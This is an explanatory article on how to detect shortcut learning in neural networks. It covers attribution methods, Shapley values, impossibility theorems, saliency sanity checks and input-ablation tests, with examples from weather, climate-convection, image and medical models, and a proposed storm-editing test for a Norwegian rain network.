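The method identified three of the four learned shortcuts precisely. For the fourth, wind, it produced "Continuous Sound", which is too vague to identify the shortcut, though someone who listened to the clips could probably work it out. Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, and the method never wrongly output any of the planted sounds, but it also produced "Beep" and "Explosion" for the applause classifier trained without laughter. Four of the six models agreed on "Beep", compared with three on "Applause".

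Bolaños and colleagues trace the beep to music cut off abruptly and the explosion to a misheard burst of clapping. Their scoring required only that the descriptions for such a classifier include the right sound, so it did not penalize these extra descriptions. A developer who didn't know the answer would have had to investigate both. The test was also fairly easy, because each planted sound accompanied its target in every training clip.

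### From a map to a suspicion

A relevance map can justify suspecting that a model relies on a particular feature. The suspicion should be stated specifically enough to identify the feature, the cases where it ought to mislead the model, and the change in output that would confirm the suspicion. For the horse classifier, the prediction was that removing the tag would lower the horse score and adding it to another picture would raise that picture's horse score. A map alone can't establish whether the model uses the feature, partly because attribution can assign relevance to the wrong input when inputs are correlated.

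For the Norwegian network, such a suspicion could come from attribution maps of its false alarms that show pressure and wind separately. If the relevance on those days lay mostly on the pressure of deep lows whose winds blew away from the coast, we would suspect that making such a low shallower on the chart, without changing its winds, would remove the false alarm.

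## What attribution cannot show when inputs are correlated

A relevance map shows which locations in the input contributed to a prediction, but not which property of the input mattered there. Making separate maps for pressure and wind doesn't solve this, because the pressure map still doesn't separate the depth of a low-pressure system from its size.

Suppose a low covers four cells of a pressure chart, each 20 hPa below normal. One model adds up the four deficits and outputs 80, so it responds to depth. Another counts the cells that are more than 10 hPa below normal and multiplies the count by 20, so it also outputs 80 but responds to size. An attribution method that credits each cell with what it adds to the output gives both models the same map, with 20 in each cell. If the low deepens to 40 hPa below normal in every cell, the first model's output doubles and the second's stays at 80.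 The low's heading is even harder to see on an attribution map, because no single cell contains it.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. In attribution, the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. For input *i* out of *n*, the score is

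φ_i = Σ_T [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ] / ( n · C(n−1, |T|) )

Here *T* runs over every subset of the other inputs, C(n−1, |T|) is the number of those subsets that are the same size as *T*, and *v(T)* is the expected output when only the inputs in *T* are known. The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output.

A network can't run with inputs missing, so computing *v(T)* requires filling them in. The *marginal* version draws the missing inputs from their usual distribution regardless of the known ones, which breaks the correlation between the two groups. The *conditional* version preserves that correlation by drawing the missing inputs from their distribution given the known ones.

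Suppose a model outputs *X* and ignores a proxy *P*. *X* and *P* are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. When *P* = *p*, the average of *X* is therefore 0.8*p*.

| Known inputs | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X only | x | x |
| P only | 0 | 0.8p |
| Both | x | x |

The score for *P* is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. In the marginal version, *P* adds nothing either way and scores 0. In the conditional version, *P* adds 0.8*p* when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it scores 0.4*p*. This leaves *x* − 0.4*p* for *X*. If *x* = 1 and *p* = 2, the proxy scores 0.8 and *X* scores 0.2, even though the model ignores the proxy.

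The opposite error is worse for somebody looking for a shortcut. If the model outputs *P* and does not use *X*, the conditional version still gives *X* a score of 0.4*x*. A rain network that responded only to a storm's depth could then appear to use the storm's path too.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is correct. A model's inputs cause its output, however the real-world quantities they measure affect one another. To find an input's effect, we should therefore set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do, which is what the marginal version does. In their example, two inputs are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, and the model returns the first. When both are 1, the conditional version gives the second input a score of 0.25, although the model never uses it.

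When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, in 2017, they instead defined its scores by the conditional version and used the marginal version as an approximation that was easier to compute. Aas, Jullum and Løland later developed closer approximations to the conditional version. The main argument for the conditional version is that the marginal one breaks correlations and so creates inputs that hardly ever occur, such as the pressure field of a deep storm with the winds of a calm day. Training does little to constrain a network's output on such inputs.

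The marginal score measures how the output changes when one input changes alone, while the conditional score measures how much knowing a feature's value helps predict the output. In the worked case, the proxy alone predicts the output fairly well, so 0.4*p* is a correct conditional score. The marginal score is better for finding out whether a model uses a proxy, provided the analyst checks whether a surprising score comes from unrealistic inputs.

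### Correlated cells on a map

On a weather chart, neighbouring cells have nearly the same values, and nobody knows the right attribution map. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, therefore made artificial data with known answers, extending a benchmark from *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021):

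1. They measured the correlations between 460 ocean cells in real maps of monthly sea-surface temperature, then strengthened them step by step to make nine correlation patterns.
2. They drew artificial temperature maps from each pattern.
3. They gave each cell its own randomly generated function and added up the results to get the target. The true contribution of a cell is the value of its own function.
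4. They trained ten networks for each pattern and each of four training-set sizes, from 1,000 to one million maps. Within each group of ten, the 360 networks differed only in their random starting weights.
5. They compared the networks' attribution maps with the true contributions and with one another.

Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement with the truth. With 1,000 training maps, average agreement even rose at first, perhaps because the task became easier. But agreement came to vary much more, with some maps matching the truth closely and others poorly, and this variation rose sharply at the sixth of the nine correlation levels. With a million training maps, agreement was high at every level.

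The Norwegian rain network trained on about 11,000 days, and correlation still made a difference in the benchmark at 10,000 maps. The comparison is only rough, because Krell and colleagues did not test convolutional networks, where they note that attribution for single cells may work less well.

The maps could have varied because the attribution methods became less accurate or because the networks had learned different functions. To find out which, the researchers set 50 random cells to zero and checked whether the output changed in proportion to the relevance of those cells, repeating this 30 times for each map. Scores did not fall much as correlation increased, so they concluded that the maps described the networks fairly accurately and that the networks differed.

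That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that Tomsett and colleagues had found such measures of faithfulness unreliable. Krell and colleagues also found that computing SHAP for a block of cells gave nearly the same result as adding up its cells' scores, which they took as further evidence that correlation had not distorted the scores. But their target was a sum of separate functions, one per cell, and for a model of that form the two calculations give the same result however strongly the cells are correlated.

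Agreement among the ten networks' maps was a good predictor of how well they matched the truth. A developer who doesn't know the truth can therefore train several networks and be wary if their maps differ. Similar maps are less informative about shortcuts, because if a proxy is simpler or larger in scale than the driver, every network may learn the proxy and the maps will then agree on the wrong feature.

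To remedy this, Krell and colleagues tested grouping neighbouring cells. Agreement with the truth improved substantially when they used two-by-two blocks instead of single cells, which suggests that networks had often spread their reliance differently among near-identical neighbours. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to use groups. It proves that scores for single features can fail even when there is only one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups.

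However, explanations can depend heavily on how researchers group the inputs. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* found this for FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, and recommends comparing several groupings. Krell and colleagues say different groupings could produce completely opposite descriptions of the model.

Grouping neighbouring cells also doesn't help separate a storm's depth from its size or heading, because all three belong to the same block.

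The original benchmark is also a reason for caution about the Norwegian maps. Krell and colleagues report that the alpha-1-beta-0 rule failed on it because the rule could not show whether a cell raised or lowered the output. The Norwegian maps were made with a similar rule in some layers of the network.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists correlation between inputs among the recurring limitations of attribution methods. It warns that when developers select inputs by their relevance, the model can keep its skill without capturing the correct mechanism.

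### Maps that barely depend on the model

Some attribution maps look convincing even though they hardly depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this dependence. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputes the map each time. The second compares the network's maps with those of another network that has memorised the same images with shuffled labels. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't be used to find a shortcut.

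The researchers applied the first test to an ImageNet classifier in 17 stages. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, failed because its map stayed almost the same throughout, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the scores had become random. The new scores' rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input, so the scores tend to be large wherever the input is large, even if the weights are meaningless.

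A network with random weights might therefore also place much of its relevance on deep lows, where the pressure anomalies are largest. Repeating the Norwegian cyclone matching with random weights would be a useful test. If the chance of a match still rose steeply with depth, the curve would not be evidence of anything the network had learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of such a test depends on the images as well as the attribution method. Guided backpropagation passed a revised test whose images combined several objects or parts of objects. The objection is reasonable, because if a picture shows one object on an empty background, the attributions for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the object simply because there is nothing else to highlight. This should be less of a problem on the Norwegian charts, which usually contain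 many cyclones.

Researchers still use the original test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it for a new image classifier. The test is best for rejecting attribution methods, since an attribution map can change with the model's weights and still be misleading.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Developers often don't know which proxy to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in that situation. They used each proxy (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to mark one class in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs.

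To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the proxy to pictures that the network had put in other classes. If more than 85 per cent of the predictions switched to the class linked to the proxy, they counted the network as relying on it. In the normal networks they used for comparison, the figure was below 10 per cent for every proxy and class.

When the researchers knew what to look for, attribution maps revealed the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. Even an accurate map can only highlight the background. It can't show that the background's sharpness mattered. A storm's depth is more like the blur than the tag, because it is a property of a region that a good forecaster would look at anyway.

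The researchers compared attribution maps for pictures without the proxy, to represent a developer who doesn't know about it. They could not conclusively tell the faulty networks from the normal ones. When the proxy was in the picture, the maps also wrongly suggested that normal networks relied on it.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants saw attribution maps, others saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. When participants did not know about the possible proxies, none of the explanations helped them detect the problem. When they did know, the only explanation that helped was *concept activation*, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. It helped only when the proxy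 was visible.

These results can be reconciled with the unexpected discovery of the horse tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at maps for pictures that contained the tag, where it was easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues likewise recommend computing maps for inputs that contain the suspected proxy and for the class it marks. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular proxy can at least look at many cases from every class and data source. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown proxies.

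### The impossibility theorems

Attribution can fail even when inputs are uncorrelated. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves results about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its output, or average output, on the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use a different input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

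The problem is easiest to see with one input, because completeness then assigns that input the whole change in score from the baseline. Suppose the input is the depth of a low-pressure system, measured in hPa below normal, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 30. One network's score rises from 0 to 0.6 as the depth increases to 10 hPa, then stays flat. Depth gets a relevance of 0.6, although making the low 5 hPa shallower or deeper would not change the score. Another network's score rises from 0 to 0.6 at 15 hPa, then falls steadily back to 0 at 30 hPa. Depth gets a relevance of 0, although making the low 5 hPa shallower would raise the score by 0.2.

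The main theorem generalises this. For any two ways a model could respond to a feature near a given case, there are two models that respond in those ways but for which the feature has the same relevance. Someone who sees only the relevance can't tell which model they have. In the worst case, they are no more likely to conclude that a model relies on the feature when it does than when it doesn't.

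The theorem has two conditions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user cares about, as average weather would for a deep storm. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way far from it, as neural networks with ReLU units generally are.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is not limited to such pairs of models constructed on paper. They show that for a simple family of one-input models, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn at random, the sign of the relevance is wrong in 25 to 50 per cent of cases under certain conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and checked whether the relevance predicted the response. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every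 test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on the three image datasets.

The image tests used single pixels, which rarely matter on their own, so these tests are weaker evidence about something as large as a hospital tag. The theorem, though, extends to groups of features.

Krell and colleagues found that plain gradients had almost no correlation with the true contributions. That doesn't contradict the findings above, because gradients don't measure contributions. Krell and colleagues say they didn't test whether attribution predicts the effect of changing an input. But that effect is usually what matters for a suspected shortcut, since we want to know whether the forecast would change if the storm were shallower but on the same path.

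The theorem doesn't cover every case. In a linear model, the standard methods recover the model's behaviour exactly, and a gradient is reliable for small enough changes. The theorem also doesn't directly cover two other methods, but that doesn't make them reliable. Conditional Shapley values aren't linear in the required sense because they give scores to inputs that the model ignores, which is itself a drawback. The scores from layer-wise relevance propagation depend on how the network computes its output as well as on what the output is.

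The most dependable alternative is to run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than an input, and we want to know whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. If we try *n* random changes, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula for the chance of detecting the effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92 per cent chance. For ten features that can vary independently, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a chance above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing every cell of a weather chart this way would be infeasible. But making a storm shallower changes all its cells together, in a single direction, so far fewer runs may be enough.

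## Removing or changing inputs

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a proxy can change the proxy in the inputs and see whether the predictions change. The result can vary widely for the same model, depending on what the developer removes, what they put in its place, whether they retrain the model, and what they measure.

### One proxy removed in three ways

The model in the earlier linear example predicts 0.42*X* + 0.47*P*, where *X* is a noisy measurement of the driver and *P* is the proxy. Its error is 0.21 with both inputs intact.

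| How the analyst removes the proxy | Error | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without it | 0.33 | How well could a model do without the proxy? |
| Set it to its mean in every case | 0.43 | How well does this model do when the proxy tells it nothing? |
| Shuffle its values among the cases | 0.64 | How well would this model do if the proxy still varied but had nothing to do with the driver? |

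Setting *P* to its mean, which is zero, leaves a prediction of 0.42*X*. The best model using *X* alone would predict 0.67*X*, so the model now responds too weakly to the driver. Training gave *X* a smaller weight because *P* supplied some of the same information.

Shuffling leaves the same small weight on *X* and also adds a random error of 0.47*P* to every prediction. The resulting error of 0.64 is what the model would have in use if the correlation vanished, so shuffling suits a developer worried about the correlation vanishing.

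Retraining a model without the proxy shows only how much useful information the proxy adds to the other inputs. It can't show how much the original model relies on the proxy, because retraining produces a different model. In the earlier classification example, a proxy three times as large as a perfect driver supplied 90 per cent of the score. A model retrained without that proxy would still classify every case correctly, so an analyst who looked only at retraining would conclude that the proxy didn't matter.

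In the same example, setting the proxy to zero in the finished model cuts the score by 90 per cent, from 10*ay* to *ay*, but accuracy stays at 100 per cent because the sign is still right. An analyst who measures only accuracy would therefore see no effect. It is best to record both the score and accuracy, and to look separately at the cases where the proxy and the driver disagree.

### Shuffling correlated inputs

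Shuffling is popular because it takes little compute and works with any model. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue that it can be highly misleading when inputs are correlated, because it creates cases that could never occur. If a medical model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling the pregnancy values marks some men as pregnant. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it extrapolates.

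They tested this on artificial data with ten inputs whose true weights they had chosen. Two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, and three independent inputs had the same true weight as those two. When the researchers shuffled one input at a time, the correlated pair ranked above the three independent inputs in random forests and neural networks, and often above another input with a larger weight. The order was correct for linear models, because a linear model's weights are the same everywhere, including in impossible cases. For the same reason, the figure of 0.64 in the linear example is sound.

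In a simpler test, the target depended on only one of two correlated inputs. A random forest gave sensible predictions where there was data. Outside that region, its predictions varied with the irrelevant input, so shuffling made that input seem important.

*Conditional shuffling* avoids most impossible cases by drawing a feature's new values from those that occur alongside the other inputs. In the linear example, the proxy has a mean of 0.53*X* and a variance of 0.57 for a given value of *X*. Drawing new values from that distribution gives an error of 0.46. Replacing each proxy value with the mean, 0.53*X*, gives an error of 0.33, the same as retraining, because the prediction becomes 0.42*X* + 0.47 × 0.53*X* = 0.67*X*.

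Conditional shuffling, however, understates a model's reliance on features that duplicate each other. If the inputs contain two identical copies of a proxy, one copy fixes the value of the other, so conditionally shuffling either one leaves the data unchanged. Retraining without one copy also leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Hooker and Mentch found that the importance of correlated inputs fell under all the alternatives they tried, and they recommend removing such inputs together. For the Norwegian rain network, the analyst therefore has to change a storm's depth in the pressure and wind maps at once, since both contain it.

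Conditional shuffling also requires a good estimate of how the inputs depend on one another, which is hard to get for whole weather charts. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, agree that unrestricted shuffling is flawed. They propose a conditional version and another that uses *knockoffs*, artificial versions of the inputs that preserve their correlations, and report that their methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

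Another problem with removing groups of inputs is that inputs can matter in combination. *Using machine learning to downscale coarse-resolution environmental variables* (2025) describes a network that predicts how frequent convective storms are across an area. The researchers retrained it without various groups of weather inputs. Wind shear (the change of wind with height) seemed to have little effect by itself but mattered through its interactions with other variables. Testing every combination was impractical because with ten groups there would be 1,023 ways to remove at least one.

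### Control ablations

Almost any change to the inputs makes a network somewhat worse, so a drop in accuracy means little without a comparison. A *control ablation* provides one by making an equally large change to something that shouldn't matter. In the chest X-ray test by Achara and colleagues, for example, covering random cells narrowed one network's accuracy gap almost as much as covering the suspected shortcut cells.

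The control should match the real ablation in every respect, except that it leaves the suspected proxy unchanged. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) applies this idea to features inside a weather network, using features that are active equally often as controls. For a storm, a suitable control might be an equally large change to the pressure and winds of a low too far away to affect Norway.

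### The convection model that used its own rain

Convection is the rising of warm, moist air that produces showers and thunderstorms. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes much larger than a single cloud, so they need a separate formula for how convection heats and dries the air in each box. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, trained a neural network to replace this formula. Its main inputs were the temperature and humidity at each height in a column of air, and it predicted the heating and moistening at each height. The training data came from a detailed simulation of an ocean-covered planet, averaged over boxes 160 km wide.

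When the researchers connected the network to a coarse atmospheric model, intense storms the size of a single grid box appeared in the tropics, and the simulation crashed within days. To find out why, they computed how much each output changed when each input rose slightly. The network was very sensitive to humidity about 12 km up. One extra gram of water per kilogram of air there made the network dry the air at all lower levels by more than 10 grams per kilogram per day.

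The network used upper-air humidity as a predictor, although the humidity was an effect of the rain. This reverses the physical order, because convection starts in the lower atmosphere and carries moisture up. When another researcher, Kuang, perturbed a detailed cloud simulation directly, the heating at each height depended mainly on the air below. In the training data, moisture at the top lasted only about three hours, so it was a reliable sign of rain at that moment.

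On stored data this did no harm. In the coupled simulation, Brenowitz and Bretherton think it created a feedback loop:

1. The upper air becomes slightly moister by chance.
2. The network predicts more rain and heating.
3. The heating makes the air rise faster.
4. The rising air carries more moisture up, and the loop repeats.

The network therefore caused its own distribution shift. In training, the rain controlled the proxy, but in the simulation the proxy controlled the rain.

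The researchers retrained the network without the upper-air inputs, dropping temperature above about 225 hPa and humidity above a level that they give as 450 hPa in one place and 375 hPa in another. The new network's responses were about a tenth as large and mostly more realistic, but they still swung widely with humidity at 500 hPa. Simulations ran for up to 100 days without crashing. Errors in temperature and humidity were half those of a version of the atmospheric model with no scheme for unresolved clouds, but that version is a weak baseline and crashed after about nine days.

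It is unclear how much removing inputs reduced the network's skill. The reduced network explained around 60 per cent of the variance in heating and moistening in the lower atmosphere, but Brenowitz and Bretherton give no such figure for the network with all the inputs. In the later part of the simulation, rainfall minus evaporation in the tropics was 40 per cent too weak, and the main tropical circulation lost half its strength. Brenowitz and Bretherton suggest that the network varied its rain too little from place to place. The network with all the inputs crashed too early for them to tell whether it would have had the same problem.

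A later project gives better evidence that shortcuts can do harm. In *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON*, Heuer, Schwabe and colleagues (2023) trained convection networks on more realistic simulations of the tropical Atlantic. The network with all the inputs scored best on stored data, but it had learned reversed links between rain and the movement of heat and moisture. A version without the rain and snow inputs scored lower but was much more stable in the coupled model and ran for the full 180 days.

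### Removing one suspect can leave another

Brenowitz and Bretherton removed the upper-air humidity and temperature together, so their experiment couldn't show which of the two caused the problem. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, examined this with a simplified calculation. They took the original network's responses to small changes in its inputs, set those for the upper-air inputs to zero, and coupled the result to a simple model of atmospheric waves. Growing waves faster than about 5 metres per second indicated that the full simulation would crash.

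| Upper-air inputs that remain | Fastest growing wave |
|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s |
| Neither | 1 m/s |

Removing only humidity, the obvious candidate, left the network unstable. The two inputs probably carry some of the same information about rain, so removing one leaves that information available through the other. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it covers small disturbances and the researchers did not retrain the network for each row. A retrained network could have relied even more on the remaining input.

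Removing upper-air inputs also failed elsewhere. Brenowitz and colleagues removed them from networks trained on another climate model, SPCAM, and the simulations still crashed. In *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model*, Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024) removed water vapour and clouds above 170 hPa and saw no significant difference, but they kept the upper-air temperature, so the test was not quite the same.

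One possible reason is how these other datasets record cause and effect. SPCAM runs a small cloud simulation inside each box and records the conditions the clouds respond to separately from their response. The model Hu and colleagues used has a similar design. In the first dataset, the inputs were snapshots every three hours, in which the rain had already moistened the upper air. The same variable can therefore be a harmful proxy in one dataset and a reasonable input in another.

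### Swapped backgrounds

In photographs, a tester can replace a suspected proxy with a realistic alternative. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Pasting leaves marks that might confuse a network, so they compared composites whose new background came from a picture of the same class with composites whose background came from a random class. The marks are similar in both, so the gap in accuracy mainly measures how much the network relies on class information in the background.

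Researchers found that networks could classify pictures better than chance from backgrounds alone. In the worst case, when the researchers searched for the most damaging background for each picture, a network could misclassify up to 87.5 per cent of objects that it otherwise recognised. More accurate networks tended to depend on backgrounds less, which suggests that better training can reduce reliance on a shortcut even when nobody targets it.

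### Texture or shape

A dispute about image networks shows how much the choice of test can affect the conclusion. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2019). Convolutional networks tended to classify these pictures by texture, while people classified them by shape. Many researchers took this to mean that such networks have a built-in bias towards texture.

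Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to how those pictures were made. The texture also contained colour and parts of outlines, and it filled more of the picture because it covered the background as well as the object. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps most edges, and they removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 pictures into 16 categories. The table gives the share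 of the original accuracy that remained.

| Who or what classified the pictures | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

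Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two rows for ResNet-50 are good evidence that reliance on local shape depends heavily on training, since the network design is the same in both. However, modern training often distorts the pictures in ways that resemble the test, and they acknowledge that this might explain part of the improvement.

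The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable because the changes were not equally strong. The researchers estimated that, on ImageNet pictures, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape. Accuracy on the smoothed pictures might have fallen much further if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between the pieces, which could lower accuracy for reasons other than the loss of shape.

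Burgert and colleagues also removed two kinds of information at once. Networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. This supports their view, though it is again unclear how completely each change removed the information it targeted.

The two experiments also measure different things, as the classification example with the oversized proxy shows. When the proxy contradicts the driver, as texture contradicts shape in the conflicting pictures, the model follows the proxy every time. When the tester removes the proxy, the model still gets every answer right from the driver, so accuracy doesn't fall. A network could therefore follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still do well when texture is removed.

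A developer should choose the test that matches the expected change. If a hospital stops putting metal tokens on its X-rays, removing the token is the right test. If another hospital uses the same token on X-rays of healthier patients, testing on images where the token and the signs of disease conflict is more informative.

Reliance on texture isn't always a fault. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same kind of network on other data, networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those for medical images relied more on colour. Fields and residential areas are partly defined by their texture, and colour can matter for diagnosing skin disease.

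### Covering the lesion

The tests so far remove a suspected proxy. The reverse test removes the driver and checks whether the model still performs well, which can reveal a shortcut even when nobody knows what the proxy is.

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained skin cancer classifiers on pictures from which they had removed all information about the lesion. The classifiers still performed far better than they should have. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of chest X-rays, which removed most of the lungs. Networks trained on what was left got results similar to those in published work on detecting COVID-19.

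Both groups trained new networks on the covered pictures, so they showed that the datasets contain usable proxies, but not that a network trained on whole pictures uses them. To test that, a developer would have to cover the lesion in the inputs to a network already trained on whole pictures, and a drop in accuracy might then be partly due to the unfamiliar black patch.

The shape of the patch can also reveal information about the diagnosis. If a tester covers the lesion exactly, its size and outline remain visible, and both are relevant to diagnosing skin cancer. A patch of the same size and position in every picture avoids this, but it has to be large enough to cover every lesion.

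### Medical questions without the image

Testing is simpler for large multimodal models, which accept text and images together, because the tester can leave out the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Readiness* that leading models often still answered medical questions correctly without the image.

*MedQA-MM* (2026) tests 13 open-model configurations on six sets of multiple-choice medical questions. Average accuracy was 62.6 per cent with the full question, 54.0 per cent with only the text, and 29.7 per cent with only the answer options. The image added just 8.6 percentage points, so a model could appear to read medical images well while getting most of its score from the text.

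A model can legitimately use some of the text, because a patient's history can narrow down the diagnosis. The researchers therefore also edited cues that had nothing to do with medicine. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points when they removed differences in length between the options, by 3.5 points when they removed conspicuous or absolute wording, and by 4.8 points when they removed words about position. These edits didn't change the medical content or the correct answer, so they are more specific evidence of a shortcut than withholding the image is.

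The researchers also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. Accuracy on these without the image was only 5.2 per cent, while guessing among four or five options would give 20 to 25 per cent. A score this far below chance suggests that the selection favoured questions that models get wrong without the image. If so, the selection partly explains the low score, and new models would test the set more fairly.

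*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares models' accuracy with correct, blank and shuffled images. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, three models were still 48 to 52 per cent accurate with blank images. One of them, whose reinforcement learning used only text, was more accurate with shuffled images (65 per cent) than with the correct ones (56 per cent). Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so chance could explain some of this gap.

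On another benchmark, SLAKE, replacing the correct images with shuffled ones lowered the original model's accuracy by 17 points. After reinforcement learning with images, the same replacement lowered it by only 6 points. The version trained with images had the highest accuracy overall, even though it seemed to depend on the images less. Developers who track only accuracy during training could miss this reduced dependence on images.

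### A proposed test for the storm question

One could test the Norwegian rain network by deepening a cyclone without moving it, then moving it without deepening it, and comparing the changes in predicted rain. Nobody has reported doing this experiment.

The test should use storms from 2017 to 2024 that were not in the network's training data. It should include deep storms that missed Western Norway, shallow ones that soaked it, and ordinary heavy-rain days. Starting with same-day forecasts keeps the test simple, because the storm's position on the map is then close to its position when the rain falls.

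**Deepen the storm.** Lowering the pressure alone would create an impossible chart, because stronger pressure differences produce stronger winds. A simple edit subtracts a smooth dip from the pressure, with depth *A* at the centre and width *L*, and adds the matching wind at each distance *r*:

pressure change = −A · e^(−r²/2L²)

added wind = ( A r / (ρ f L²) ) · e^(−r²/2L²)

Here ρ is the density of the air and *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The added wind circulates anticlockwise around the low. At 60° north, a dip of 10 hPa with a width of 500 km adds at most about 9 metres per second, which is a large change. These formulas treat the wind as a balance between pressure and rotation. Around a strong low, the air also follows a tight curve, which makes the balanced wind weaker. A careful version would correct for that and for the difference between pressure at sea level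 and wind 1.5 km up.

The edited storms should stay within the range of the network's previous inputs. Most of the cyclones matched to its predictions had central pressures between 945 and 991 hPa, so deepening a storm from 970 to 960 hPa would be reasonable.

To move the storm, the tester separates its pressure and winds from the surrounding weather, shifts them by a few hundred kilometres, and blends the edges. The storm's central pressure has to stay the same. If the storm moves north or south, its winds need a small adjustment because the Coriolis parameter *f* changes with latitude.

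One control is to cut the storm out and paste it back in the same place, which should leave the forecast unchanged. Another is to deepen a distant low, such as one in the North Pacific, by the same amount.

A deeper storm can bring more rain, so the tester needs a standard for judging the network's response. To get one, the tester can run a physical weather model from the same edited charts, with the moist air moved along with the storm. They can repeat each run with slightly different starting conditions and calculate the share of runs in which rainfall exceeds 23.2 mm, the network's threshold for heavy rain.

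The network's output is not directly comparable with that share, because training gave heavy-rain days 19 times the weight of other days. For an ideal network, an output of *q* corresponds to a real probability of

q / ( q + 19(1 − q) )

It would be sensible to check this correction on unedited days first, because real networks are often overconfident.

The most informative comparison is between storms whose winds reach the coast and storms whose winds blow elsewhere:

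| | Deepen a storm whose winds reach the coast | Deepen a storm whose winds miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely effect on the physical model's rain | More rain | Little change |
| Network that combines depth with path | Forecast rises | Little change |
| Network that uses depth as a proxy | Forecast rises | Forecast rises |

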